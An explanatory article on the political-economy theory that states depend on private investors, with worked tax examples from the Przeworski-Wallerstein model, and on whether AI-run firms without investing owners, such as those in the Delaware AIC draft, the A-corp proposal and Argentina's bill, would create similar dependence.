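# State dependence on AI-run production that has no investing owner

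## How governments come to depend on private investors

In political economy, a government is structurally dependent when it needs investment or output that it does not control, and that need limits the policies it can adopt. In capitalist democracies, most investment comes from private owners, and no official can order them to build a factory or hire staff. Political scientists and sociologists worked out the consequences mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, partly to explain why elected left-wing governments so often retreated from their programmes. The concept has a new application because artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to run a large share of production, and it is not obvious that such production would respond to government policy as private investors do.

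The theory centers on the investing owner, a party that decides whether to invest, keeps the profit, and could use the money for something else.

### From a tax rise to a lost election

A hypothetical manufacturer is considering a plant that would earn 12 percent a year before tax on the money invested. With a 25 percent profit tax, the owners would keep 9 percent. They could get only 7 percent elsewhere, so they would build. If a new government doubled the tax to 50 percent, they would keep only 6 percent from the plant and would invest elsewhere. The theory assumes only that owners compare returns in this way. They need not dislike the government or have any opinion about the tax.

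One cancelled plant has little effect on a government's finances, but a new tax can lead thousands of owners to cancel investments within the same few months. Builders and machine makers then lose orders, firms hire fewer people, and people without work spend less in the shops. Revenue falls just as more people claim benefits, so a tax intended to pay for better schools may raise much less than the finance ministry had planned. Voters blame the government and remove it, or the government expects this and withdraws the tax. Governments with experience of this don't propose the tax in the first place.

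This last outcome is hard to observe because when ministers drop a plan before announcing it, investment does not fall and historians have no public quarrel to find. This kind of influence is usually called structural power, meaning the influence an actor has, without lobbying or threats, because others depend on what it does. Woll (2016) includes anticipation in the definition: one actor's structural advantage can lead others to foresee its reactions and adjust to them in advance.

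### A penalty that nobody has to organise

The best-known version of the argument comes from *Politics and Markets* (1977) by Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale. Lindblom had helped to found pluralism, the theory that policy emerges from bargaining among many competing interest groups. The book partly corrected that theory by arguing that business was not just another interest group. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* sets out the reasoning. Company owners and managers make decisions with large public consequences, such as where to build, which technology to use and how to organise the work. Jobs, prices and growth depend on those decisions, and a bad enough result can bring down a government. Yet officials in a market economy cannot command companies to perform and can only induce them with tax breaks, subsidies, roads, favourable laws and help with exports. An official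 who understands this will grant business a privileged position, and in Lindblom's words "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so".

Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison" argues that many market reforms automatically trigger a punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. In Lindblom's account, the punishment is automatic because it results from many decisions that people make for their own reasons, without anyone having to decide to punish. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) illustrates this by asking why no political party doubles the minimum wage overnight or imposes the strictest possible environmental rules on industry, even though some voters would like both. Parties hold back because they expect layoffs and capital flight, the movement of money out of the country. The prisoner in Lindblom's title is policy-making, though the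 market represses change without stopping it completely.

The sociologist Fred Block reached a similar conclusion from the Marxist side. His 1977 essay, now available from Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, described a division of labour between capitalists and "state managers", his term for those who run the state apparatus. Block disagreed with fellow Marxists who explained government policy by the will of a ruling class that knew its own collective interest. In his account, capitalists look after their profits and generally don't know what it takes to keep the whole social order going. State managers have to care about the whole order because they lose their positions if it fails. They need a reasonable level of economic activity because taxes and borrowing depend on it, and because public support drops sharply when unemployment rises and goods run short. Private investment largely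 determines that level, so investors collectively hold a veto, whether or not any of them thinks of it as one.

The veto depends on business confidence. A firm considering whether to invest in a country looks at wages and the size of the market, but also at whether the society is stable, whether taxes are likely to rise, and whether officials interfere. Business confidence is the sum of these judgements across the economy, and Block stresses that it is crude. It falls during political turmoil and recovers when somebody restores order, however brutally. It can even fall in response to reforms that would help capitalists in the long run.

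Block then traces what happens when a left-wing government wins an election and tries to carry out major reforms:

- Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency.
- If the government presses on, firms raise prices to protect their profits, the trade balance worsens, capital leaves and foreign lenders hold back.
- To defend its programme the government imposes controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange. These hit owners directly, since they can no longer set their prices, be sure of getting parts from abroad or move their assets to safety.
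- Domestic investment drops, unemployment and shortages spread, and the government's popularity collapses.
- The government can now give in, or it can take over private firms, a step for which it has not prepared its own voters. Usually it falls, at an election, in parliament or to the army.

Block drew this sequence from several twentieth-century cases, including Chile under Salvador Allende, the socialist president whom the army overthrew in 1973. Block concedes that conspiracies occur in such cases but argues that they are unnecessary, because owners who each follow a narrow economic calculation are enough to paralyse the government. Since Block built the scenario from known cases, it illustrates the theory better than it tests it. Chile is also a difficult example because the United States worked covertly against Allende, and nobody can know what would have happened without that interference.

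Block holds that investors' veto over government policy weakens in major wars, when the government controls capital flows and military orders replace private investment. It also weakens in deep depressions, because investment is already so low that owners have little left to withdraw. Franklin Roosevelt took the United States off the gold standard in 1933, a step that would normally have set off massive capital flight, but investors stayed because the country was still a safer place for money than the alternatives. The reforms that followed included public pensions and legal support for unions. Once recovery began, Block argues, the veto returned. Its strength therefore depends on how much of the economy's activity comes from private investment at the time and whether owners have anywhere better to move their money.

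### Lobbying, donations and capital strikes

Companies also influence governments more visibly, by lobbying and funding election campaigns, and through managers who move in and out of public office. Lindblom and Block both acknowledged this influence but treated it as separate from governments' dependence on private investment. Lindblom described it as a second channel, in which business has more money than other groups, existing organisations to use and easier access to officials. Block called it "the icing on the cake". Lobbying works only while companies keep doing it, whereas a finance minister would have to consider how a new tax would affect investment even if nobody lobbied.

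Some evidence suggests that organised lobbying is less effective than its reputation. American Affairs cites a study in which Mark A. Smith examined well over 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Companies unite mostly on prominent issues, where politicians have an electoral reason to listen to voters. The finding indicates that lobbying has limited influence, but it does not show that governments' dependence on private investors makes up the difference.

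In real cases, lobbying is hard to separate from a state's need for investment. Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in 2022 in Brandenburg, a thinly populated German state of about two and a half million people. The factory cost an estimated five billion euros and was initially to employ 12,000 people, in a state with a yearly output of about 74 billion euros. Elon Musk met the state's prime minister and economics minister in person, the kind of access lobbyists seek. But Brandenburg, like other German states, had reason to want the factory before these meetings. The project required new zoning plans and access roads, clearing 300 hectares of forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. The state did not give way on everything. Environmental tests and objections from civil society groups delayed the final permit, and production that Tesla had planned for July 2021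 had still not begun at the start of 2022.

A capital strike is a broad fall in private investment in response to policy, whether or not anyone coordinates it. Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018), in *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, studied policymaking in the executive branch under Barack Obama and concluded that scholars had overrated donations and lobbying. They found that businesses sometimes deliberately withheld investment while demanding policy changes, and that at other times a threat, a hint of falling confidence or some talk about jobs was enough. Jacobin's *When Capitalists Go on Strike* (2017) describes a manufacturer that would not invest in the United States until the government cut taxes and loosened regulation, and the head of a technology firm who said that $181 billion held in an overseas tax haven would not come back without "a fair rate".

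Statements like these are threats, so they do not fit neatly under a definition of structural power that excludes threats. They work only because the government needs the money and the firm can withhold it. *The Secret to Corporate Power*, a book extract by the same three researchers in YES! Magazine, traces the political power of banks and corporations to their power over the economy. A government can bargain with a firm that deliberately withholds investment to press a demand. In an uncoordinated strike, thousands of owners have each shelved a project, so the government has nobody to bargain with and can only change the policy or wait.

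### How strong the constraint is

Stated without qualification, the theory predicts that business has more influence over government than it does. Governments do tax and regulate companies against their wishes, and Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, notes that earlier scholars struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence with how often business loses political battles.

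Duane Swank's *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (1992) tested the claim statistically, using yearly data for 16 affluent democracies from 1965 to 1984. As the theory predicts, low rates of business investment went together with reductions in the tax burden on companies, and the reductions were larger during economic crises. In hard times, low investment also went together with cuts in personal income tax. But the tax response was relatively small and varied with the political context. Swank concluded that governments had choices, and that under some governments lower company taxes may have been part of a package that also served their core voters.

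The study supports the view that investors constrain governments, but only loosely. The strength of the constraint is hard to measure for two reasons. First, tax records show what governments did once investment was already low, but not which taxes ministers never proposed because they feared the reaction. If Lindblom is right, much of the effect lies in those unproposed taxes, so the measured response may understate the real one. Second, any government might cut taxes in a slump simply to revive spending. The cuts in personal income tax look more like this than like a concession to owners, and to the extent that company tax cuts had the same motive, the figures overstate the dependence.

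Swank's result on crises also seems to conflict with Block, who expected hard times to free governments from private investors. The two may be describing different kinds of hard times. No downturn between 1965 and 1984 was as severe as the collapse of the early 1930s, and in an ordinary recession a government still has a lot of private investment to lose.

Later work has added that companies also depend on states, which regulate their access to markets. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, discusses the case of banks. Countries with bigger financial sectors had larger bank bailouts as a share of national income, as one would expect if governments could not let their banks fail. But the biggest banks in the American market make most of their money there and can hardly leave, so they also depend on the American authorities. Culpepper concludes that structural power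 does not dictate outcomes and need not work automatically. The strength of an owner's veto depends on the owner's alternatives, a condition that Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein had already examined in a formal model in 1988.

### Why AI raises the question

States depend on their citizens as well as on investors. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments have served their people partly because they needed their labour, taxes and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper suggests that this need may have mattered more than elections, which are the more visible part of the relationship. It draws a comparison with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These states have less need to listen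 to their citizens, and can use the money to keep the loyalty of the elites and the army.

According to the paper, if AI systems come to do much of the work, they will also generate much of the tax revenue. The state would then rely less on its citizens' skills and more on AI systems and their profits. The argument rests on history and analogy, since no state has yet lived mainly on taxes from AI. It focuses on what citizens could lose and leaves open what the state would owe to whoever it came to depend on instead, who may also set conditions.

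If parliament raises a tax, the company that holds an oil drilling licence may stop drilling, even though the field can still produce. The government is therefore constrained by its dependence on the company. AI-run firms, businesses in which AI systems make the day-to-day decisions, already exist on a small scale, and as long as human investors own them, the minister faces much the same problem that Lindblom described. Automation would change one part of that problem, because a fall in investment eliminates few jobs where few people work. The government would still depend on the firms for revenue, and it could depend on them even more if people who no longer earned wages came to live on public payments financed by taxes on AI production.

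The mechanism that makes governments depend on private investors is harder to apply to production that AI systems run with no investing owner. The government would need the output as much as before. But the mechanism starts with someone who compares a 6 percent return with a 7 percent return and moves money to the higher one, and it is unclear who, or what, would do that here.

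## What the mechanism requires

Whether anything other than a human investor could constrain a government in the same way depends on which features of the investor produce the constraint. A formal model has to state those features explicitly. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) presents the best-known model of this kind. The two began working together in 1974, when Wallerstein took Przeworski's course on the Marxist theory of the state at the University of Chicago. As Frieden and Przeworski recall in *General Introduction*, both came to think that the theory rested on a poor understanding of the capitalist economy, so Wallerstein went to the economics department, then a stronghold of free-market thinking, to gain a better understanding.

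### Owners, workers and the government

The 1988 model followed a 1982 model of wages, in which a single union represents all workers and chooses what share of output goes to labour. Identical competing firms then decide how much to invest. Workers spend everything they earn, so all investment comes out of profits. The union anticipates the firms' response when it chooses, so the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the union takes a larger share now, firms invest less and there is less output to share later. A union that cares about its members' future income therefore asks for much less than it could get. Przeworski, introducing this work in a volume of Wallerstein's selected writings, adds that the result holds only if everyone is patient enough, investment is productive enough, and workers cannot take over the firms and run them themselves.

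In the 1988 model, the government can also redistribute income by taxing owners and paying transfers to wage earners. Owners divide their profits between investment and their own consumption, aiming for the best stream of consumption over time. The government can tax all profits, which lowers what owners keep from each unit they invest, or it can tax only the profits they spend on themselves.

In a textbook model of the owner's choice, a 1 percent rise in consumption is worth the same to the owner at any level of wealth, an assumption economists call logarithmic utility. The owner's best plan is then to spend a fixed fraction of wealth each year and reinvest the rest of the profit. An owner with wealth K, a net return r and a rate of impatience ρ spends ρK and invests (r − ρ)K. With wealth of 1,000, a return of 10 percent and impatience of 4 percent, profit is 100, of which the owner spends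 40 and invests 60.

The government wants to raise 20 for wage earners. If it taxes all profits, the net return falls to 8 percent. The owner still spends 40, so investment drops from 60 to 40. A wage rise that cost the owner 20 would have the same effect. If the government instead taxes the 40 that the owner takes out at 50 percent, the owner pays 20 and consumes the other 20. Neither r nor ρ has changed, so investment stays at 60, and the whole transfer comes out of the owner's consumption. The owner cannot avoid the tax by spending sooner, because it raises the price of consumption by the same proportion every year.

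For this reason Przeworski and Wallerstein call the theory false "in a static sense", meaning when the taxes are already in place. They conclude that, with the right taxes and transfers, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners.

Later writers have often read the article differently. In *Class struggle and distribution in the United States*, Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2025) separate a weak version of the theory from a strong one. The weak version holds that capitalism puts some limits on labour's share of income, which hardly anyone disputes. In the strong version, any attempt to raise labour's share above a certain level makes owners invest less until the share falls back. They quote a sentence from the 1988 article as a famous statement of the strong version. It says that any extra income for wage earners "reduces total investment,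 dollar for dollar". This seems to contradict the article's conclusion, but the two are compatible if the sentence covers wage rises and ordinary profit taxes and not taxes on uninvested profits, as in the example above.

### One project under different taxes

For example, an owner can put 100 into a project that returns 112 after a year, or into an untaxed alternative that pays 5 percent. The owner's hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which an investor will go ahead, is therefore 5 percent.

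A 50 percent tax on the profit of 12 leaves the owner with 6, so the owner invests. A 60 percent tax leaves 4.80, so the owner does not. The owner stops investing once 12(1 − t) falls below 5, which happens when the tax rate t exceeds about 58 percent. A government that taxes slightly above that rate loses the project and the tax revenue from it.

The result changes if the owner can deduct the full cost of the project from other taxable income. The deduction saves the owner 100t in tax, so the project really costs 100(1 − t). A year later the tax applies to the entire 112, which leaves 112(1 − t). The owner's return is

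112(1 − t) / 100(1 − t) − 1 = 12 percent

at any tax rate below 100 percent. An owner who decides against the project has nothing to deduct. At a rate of 60 percent, that owner would pay 60 in tax and have only 40 to put into the alternative.

| Tax | Owner pays | Owner receives after a year | Return | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on profit | 100 | 106 | 6% | Invest |
| 60% on profit | 100 | 104.80 | 4.8% | Withhold |
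| 60%, cost fully deductible | 40 | 44.80 | 12% | Invest |
| Fully deductible at 50%, rate expected to rise to 60% | 50 | 44.80 | −10.4% | Withhold |

The economist E. Cary Brown set out the principle in 1948. With a full deduction, the government in effect becomes a partner in the project. On a project that costs 100 and returns 112 a year later, a government taxing at 60 percent gives up 60 in revenue at the start and receives 67.20 at the end. If it could have earned 5 percent elsewhere, its 60 would have grown to 63, so it gains 4.20, which is 60 percent of the 7 by which the project beats the alternative. The tax therefore takes a share of the return above 5 percent without affecting the decision to invest. It can raise much more from investments made long ago, because owners get no new deduction when they withdraw money to spend.

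In *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995) showed that the argument holds in their model even when owners can move their money abroad. As long as tax rates are stable, a government with the right kind of tax can collect substantial revenue from uninvested profits without affecting private investment. They concluded that freer movement of capital did not convincingly explain the fall in tax rates over the previous fifteen years.

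Such a tax is hard to run. A new firm with no other income gets little from a deduction unless the government pays it a refund. Tax officials have to tell investment from consumption that owners have labelled as investment, such as a company aircraft. Firms can also report their profits in a country where they do little business. But these administrative problems don't explain why a government that could use such a tax would need to cut company taxes when investment was low, as Swank found governments did to a modest extent. The other half of the 1988 article suggests a reason.

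### Taxes that owners see coming

Przeworski and Wallerstein found that even if a policy can redistribute income without reducing investment once it is in force, it can still reduce investment while owners are waiting for it to take effect. They describe this as dependence "in a dynamic sense".

In the last row of the table, the owner deducts the cost at this year's rate of 50 percent but expects to pay 60 percent on the proceeds. The project costs the owner 50 after the deduction and brings back 44.80 after tax. If the owner instead pays the tax now and puts the remaining 50 into the untaxed alternative, it grows to 52.50. Even an expected rise to 54 percent would stop the project, although a permanent rate of 54 or even 90 percent would not. Wallerstein and Przeworski found the same pattern across borders, where mobile capital tightens the limits on taxation only when investors expect future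 taxes to rise.

Democratic governments can hardly avoid giving such warnings. A party that wants to tax owners usually has to say so in a campaign, win the election and pass a law, and owners can withhold investment throughout. *Social Democracy and Distributive Conflict in the UK, 1950-2010* (Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani, 2013) quotes the lesson from a book by Przeworski that left-wing governments may serve their own voters best by assuring owners that they will not pursue such policies. It also cites research by Mark Wickham-Jones showing that the British Labour Party based its programmes on a belief in structural dependence from around 1990, when it was in opposition. Such assurances are hard to make credible because owners know, before they build a factory, that a government can later tax its profits without losing the building.

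The effect does not appear in every version of the model. In the textbook case with wealth of 1,000, where the owner can only spend or reinvest, announcing the tax on uninvested profits changes nothing before it takes effect. The owner wants to consume more before the tax starts but also needs to save more to live on afterwards, and with logarithmic utility these two motives cancel exactly. Owners more willing to shift consumption between years would invest less, and owners who want a steady standard of living would invest more. These preferences stop mattering once owners can put the money somewhere the tax does not apply, because 52.50 is more than 44.80 however they plan to use it.

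France offers some evidence that owners may react less than the model implies. A left-wing coalition won the 1981 election with an ambitious pro-labour programme, so owners had good reason to expect redistribution. Fiorio and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Daniele Girardi, who found that the programme had no negative effect on total business investment, which moved in line with that of other industrialised countries from 1981 to 1983. This counts against the common view that the coalition's difficulties proved investors had punished it, but one country over three years cannot settle the matter.

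### Five conditions

The mechanism needs all of the following:

1. Some party other than the government controls investment.
2. That party cares about the net return, meaning what it keeps after taxes and other costs of policy.
3. It has an outside option, some other use for the money.
4. It expects the policy to affect the net return.
5. The government needs the investment or what the investment produces.

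**Control.** If the government controls investment, it can raise the tax to 60 percent and build the project anyway, much as governments did in the war economies that Block described. It still has to find the 100, but nobody can refuse to spend it. Control can also be missing because nobody makes a decision. A firm's charter might oblige it to reinvest all its after-tax profit in the same business. A higher tax would leave the firm less to invest, but the government would hold exactly the amount the firm had lost and could invest it instead.

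The mechanism requires **concern for the net return**. A party that does not care how much it keeps after tax will build as much at a tax rate of 60 percent as at 50. Public services come close to this. Fiorio and colleagues exclude government employees from their American data because profitability does not drive government employment, at least not directly, so the researchers would not expect lower profits to reduce it. Socialist firms and AI systems with aims other than profit may also lack this concern, although policy could still affect them through those aims.

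**The owner needs an outside option.** The better the alternative, the lower the tax at which the owner withdraws. If the untaxed alternative paid 9 percent, the owner in the example would refuse to invest at any tax above 25 percent. If the only alternative were cash that earned nothing, the owner would invest at any tax below 100 percent. An owner who could not even hold cash could not withhold investment.

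The theory does little to explain where the hurdle rate comes from. Fiorio, Mohun and Veneziani (2020), in *Class, Power and the Structural Dependence Thesis*, object that both Lindblom and Przeworski make investment depend on "sufficient" profits without defining the term. Stated this way, the theory is compatible with almost any level of profit. If the level owners insist on can change over time, a government might be able to lower it.

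To find out how tight the limits are, the same article tracked wages as a share of British output from 1892 to 2018. It found some evidence of the short cycles the theory predicts, in which a rising wage share cuts into profits, employment falls, and the wage share falls back. Over the long run, however, the wage share varied much more than the strong version of the theory allows, and the power of organised labour helped explain the variation. This suggests that owners did not insist on the same share of income in every period, though a share of income is only a rough guide to the return on a new project.

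The American results are less informative about the profit that owners require. In the 2025 study, the trend in the share of income going to production and other nonsupervisory workers peaked at 60.2 percent in 1959 and later fell substantially, within a range of about 40 to 60 percent. Much of what these workers lost went to the pay of supervisors and executives, so the figures show large changes in how wages were divided.

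**Expectations about policy.** A tax with a full deduction at a stable rate removes this condition, because the owner earns 12 percent with or without the tax. A tax that takes owners by surprise also removes it, at least for investments they have already made. Expectations can do damage even if the policy doesn't change. If owners wrongly believe the rate will rise from 50 to 60 percent, they withhold investment this year, and the government loses the project without gaining any revenue from a higher tax.

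**The government must need the project.** Suppose the project is a casino in a country that lives on oil revenue and has plenty of other jobs. A 60 percent tax drives the owner away as before, but the finance minister can ignore the loss. Removing any of the other conditions stops policy from causing the party to withhold, while removing this one only takes away the pressure on the government to change its policy.

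### Whether the investor has to be a person

None of the five conditions mentions a human being. In the 1988 model, however, the investors are people who consume. They want a return because profits pay for later consumption, and they have an outside option because they can always spend the money now. For the mechanism to work without such investors, something else has to provide both a decision rule that depends on the net return and an alternative use for the money.

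A fund might follow a written rule that leaves nobody any discretion. It finances any project with an expected after-tax return above 5 percent and otherwise buys foreign bonds that pay 5 percent. A given project might meet this test at a profit tax of 50 percent but not at 60 percent. If the government raises the tax from 50 to 60 percent, the fund buys the bonds instead, and if the government lowers it again, the fund finances the project. A finance minister would see the same fall in investment as with a human owner and would have the same reason to reverse the increase.

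Both results of the 1988 model apply to the fund. With a full deduction and a stable tax rate, the project yields 12 percent after tax, so the rule requires the fund to go ahead. If the tax rate is about to rise from 50 to 60 percent, the rule requires the fund to buy bonds instead.

The investors in Block's essay, which Jacobin republished, did not need to think as a class, but each had to look after their own profits. With the fund, nobody has to do even that when policy changes. But somebody had to write the rule, and in practice that person would have been acting for savers or pensioners who wanted the return. Such a fund shows that no human has to make the decision, but not that a hurdle rate would exist if no human had ever wanted a return.

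A fixed rule could also constrain a government more rigidly than an owner would. According to Block, investors kept their money in the United States in 1933 because the alternatives were worse. The owner in the example would likewise accept a net return of 4.8 percent if foreign bonds paid only 1 percent. The fund would keep refusing until somebody rewrote the rule. But a government may find a rule easier to change than an owner's mind. If it ordered the fund to accept 4 percent, the savers behind the fund would object, but it is less clear who would object if the fund had no savers.

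Investment would fall by the same amount whether or not a person made the decision, but the difference matters for some questions about democracy. *Popular sovereignty, State autonomy, and private property* (1986) defines a people as collectively sovereign if only conditions "independent of anyone's will" limit what it can choose. By this definition, a people remains sovereign if a drought ruins its budget, but not if an owner's refusal to invest does. The fund's rule is harder to classify because it expresses the will of whoever wrote it but does not depend on what anyone wants today.

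### When nobody consumes the profits

The 1988 model is about how owners and wage earners divide consumption. One could therefore object that the trade-off it studies disappears without owners who consume. Nobody would take profits for personal use, so the government would have no rich consumers to tax, and nobody would have a reason to stop investing.

The objection is correct about the division of consumption. In the earlier case, wealth of 1,000 made a profit of 100. If that wealth belongs to a firm that reinvests everything because it has no other use for money, a tax on uninvested profits raises nothing. To raise 20 for its citizens, the government has to tax money that the firm would have reinvested, so investment falls from 100 to 80. With an owner who consumed, the 20 could come out of the owner's consumption, but investment was already only 60.

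The loss is again dollar for dollar, but nobody is withholding anything. The government holds the 20 and can invest it if it changes its mind. Every society, including one where the state owns everything, has to choose between consuming more now and investing for later. A finance minister in this position has a difficult budget but does not depend on an investor's decision.

The objection fails if the firm has another use for its money. Suppose a firm with no interest in consumption can buy foreign bonds at 5 percent and follows the fund's rule. When the profit tax reaches 60 percent, the firm takes the whole 100 out of the project. The government collects none of the 7.20 in tax it expected, and the country loses a plant that would have produced 112. A firm without that option would have stayed and paid the tax. Structural dependence begins when a tax can make the country lose much more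 than the government collects.

Consumption is only one possible outside option. Even if nobody consumed its profits, an AI-run firm might hold cash, buy foreign assets or pay for computing capacity in another country. Its options, and whether anyone could stop it from using them, would depend partly on who had the legal right to the profits.

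## Who owns AI-run firms, and what having no investing owner would mean

In April 2026 a small shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco with an AI agent named Luna as its manager. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without asking for approval at each one. As Quinn reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026), Luna chooses stock, sets prices, runs daily operations, hires employees and posts monthly updates on the shop's blog. The shop is an experiment in how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own.

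None of these tasks makes Luna an investing owner. Luna could choose every product on the shelves and still have no say in whether to open a second shop or what happens to the profit.

### Control, profit and money

Owning a business combines three things that can belong to different parties. The first is control of investment, the power to decide whether the business expands, shrinks or closes. A manager can order stock without having this power. The second is the residual claim, the right to what is left after the firm has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The third is the supply of funds, which may come from the owner, lenders or past profits. Whoever supplies funds has influence as long as they can refuse to supply more.

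Someone who opens a bakery with their own savings supplies the money, decides what to spend it on, and holds the residual claim. In a large company with shares on the stock market, managers choose the projects, shareholders hold the residual claim, and much of the money comes from past profits.

Investors care about a firm's net return because they hold the residual claim, and their outside option is to put their funds elsewhere. AI can take over the firm's management without changing either of these, or who controls investment.

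### Six ways to own the same firm

Suppose an AI system manages a parcel-delivery firm that makes a profit of 1 million a year. Its vans, customers and software stay the same, and only its ownership changes.

| Owner | Who decides on investment | Who holds the residual claim | Where the money comes from | Is there an investing owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A family | The family, which can overrule the AI | The family | The family, lenders, past profits | Yes |
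| The state | A ministry | The treasury | The treasury, lenders, past profits | Not outside the government |
| A foundation | The foundation's board | The foundation, for its stated purpose | Endowment, lenders, past profits | Yes, but no person keeps the profit |
| Many passive shareholders | Mostly the management, here the AI | The shareholders | Past profits, lenders, new shares | Only in divided form |
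| Nobody identifiable (an unowned AI agent) | The agent | Nobody | The agent's earnings | No |
| The AI system itself, with legal property | The AI system | The AI system | Its own property | Yes, but not a human one |

The family is in the same position as the owners in Lindblom's account of business and government. It can leave every daily decision to the AI and still refuse to buy new vans.

If the state owns the firm, the government can spend the million on schools or vans, and no outside owner can withhold it. Lenders could still refuse to finance an expansion. The government might also give the AI manager a fixed target and promise not to interfere, as some governments do with central banks. The ministry would then no longer control the firm in practice, although the profit would still go to the treasury.

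A foundation is a legal body with assets and a purpose but no owners. Its board could sell the delivery firm and buy bonds, so it has an outside option. It also has some reason to want a good return, because pursuing its purpose costs money. But no board member is entitled to the profit, and the board may prefer to keep the firm going at a return that a family owner would reject.

Passive shareholders have the residual claim but rarely use whatever control comes with it. If a saver sells shares because of a new tax, another saver buys them and the firm keeps its vans. Money leaves the firm only if the management pays it out, so the firm's response to the tax depends largely on the instructions the management has been given. If shareholders have told the AI to earn at least 5 percent after tax, it will act like the fund with the written rule.

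If nobody owns the firm, the million accumulates in an account that the agent controls. The agent may still be able to choose between buying new vans and buying computing capacity abroad, so a firm without an owner may still have an outside option. But no one is entitled to a return, and no one loses personally if the government taxes away the whole profit.

An AI system that owned property would meet every part of the definition of an investing owner. Giving AI systems property rights would therefore add a new kind of investing owner, whose response to policy would depend on its objectives.

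### The Delaware draft

Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. A draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new type of business, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent would manage an AIC and conduct its business, and the company could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

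Each AIC would have exactly one "member", either a living person or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or limited liability company (LLC). For now, only Delaware entities could be members, because the bill allows AICs only inside a supervised trial that is closed to individuals. A person who wanted to own an AIC would first have to set up an ordinary company to act as its member.

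The member holds the right to profits and distributions, which are transfers of property from the company to its member. The member must also put in enough cash at the start to meet a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State sets, and add more whenever the company falls short. Creditors can enforce this duty. In return, the member is generally not liable for the company's debts, except in cases such as fraud.

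Control is more divided. The agent runs the business, but the member may change the agent's abilities and training. If the company loses its agent, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. Either the agent or the member can decide to pay out money. The member can also dissolve the company at any time and collect whatever remains after its debts are paid.

The member therefore has an outside option, within limits. Suppose an AIC has assets of $500,000 and debts of $200,000, and the minimum capital is $100,000. The member could withdraw a little under $200,000 and invest it elsewhere, as long as the company kept at least $100,000 in cash and enough capital for its business. To withdraw more, the member would have to close the company. Delaware would tax an AIC as a partnership, which normally means the company's profits count as the member's income.

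An AIC that lost its member would have to dissolve. The draft also bars one AIC from being the member of another, which prevents the simplest chains of AI-managed companies owning each other. But it does not require a human to own the corporation or LLC that serves as member.

The bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. It would need a three-fifths majority in both houses. If enacted, it would give each company 24 months to complete its test, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

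### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a similar company for a different reason. AI systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear, which makes it hard to identify which one caused a harm. The paper's solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal person that humans own and AI systems run.

The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and an action would count as the company's only if it carried a certificate made with that key. The manager could issue more limited credentials to other AI systems, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would let a bank or supplier check each credential. It would also record the company's owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was recorded there.

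An A-corp would be harder to own anonymously than an AIC. An AIC's Delaware filing would name its member, but that member could be an LLC, and Arbel and colleagues point out that many states do not make LLCs disclose their owners. An A-corp must be traceable to identifiable humans. Their proposal also goes beyond a trial, because they want the law eventually to require an A-corp for any AI agent that acts in public.

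The design does not settle who benefits from the company's assets. It relies on AI managers looking after those assets because they need resources for their own goals. But the human owner has a legal claim to the same assets and, according to a footnote, could take all of them as dividends and wind the company up. The footnote's alternative is that an owner might pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets as it likes. If the delivery firm were an A-corp and its owner set aside 50,000 of the million for the AI's projects, the owner would still be the investor, with the other 950,000 and the power to stop the salary.

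Arbel and colleagues also discuss the fear that such companies could end up controlling much of the economy. They reply that somebody will receive the gains from automation in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They add that taxes may distort AI systems' behaviour less than people's, because AI systems may have no clear sense of leisure. That may be right about how hard the AI works, but it does not address how taxes affect the human owner's decision to invest.

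### Companies without shareholders

Argentina's government went further in May 2026, when it sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 companies law and create a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots. Futurism quotes President Javier Milei as saying that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold such a company accountable. Milei replied in a June statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), that legal personhood gives a company its own assets, which people it has cheated can claim.

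The bill still relied on people, as The Next Web explained in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026). Even its most autonomous type of company needed a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. In August, while the bill was in the Senate, the government dropped the idea of automated companies with no human participation. AI companies would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) describes automated companies as the main subject of the changes.

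A person may have to answer for a company's debts or misconduct without having any right to its profits, so a company could meet the new requirement and still have no human with a residual claim. Delaware's draft ties responsibility to profit, because the member who must supply the capital also receives the profits.

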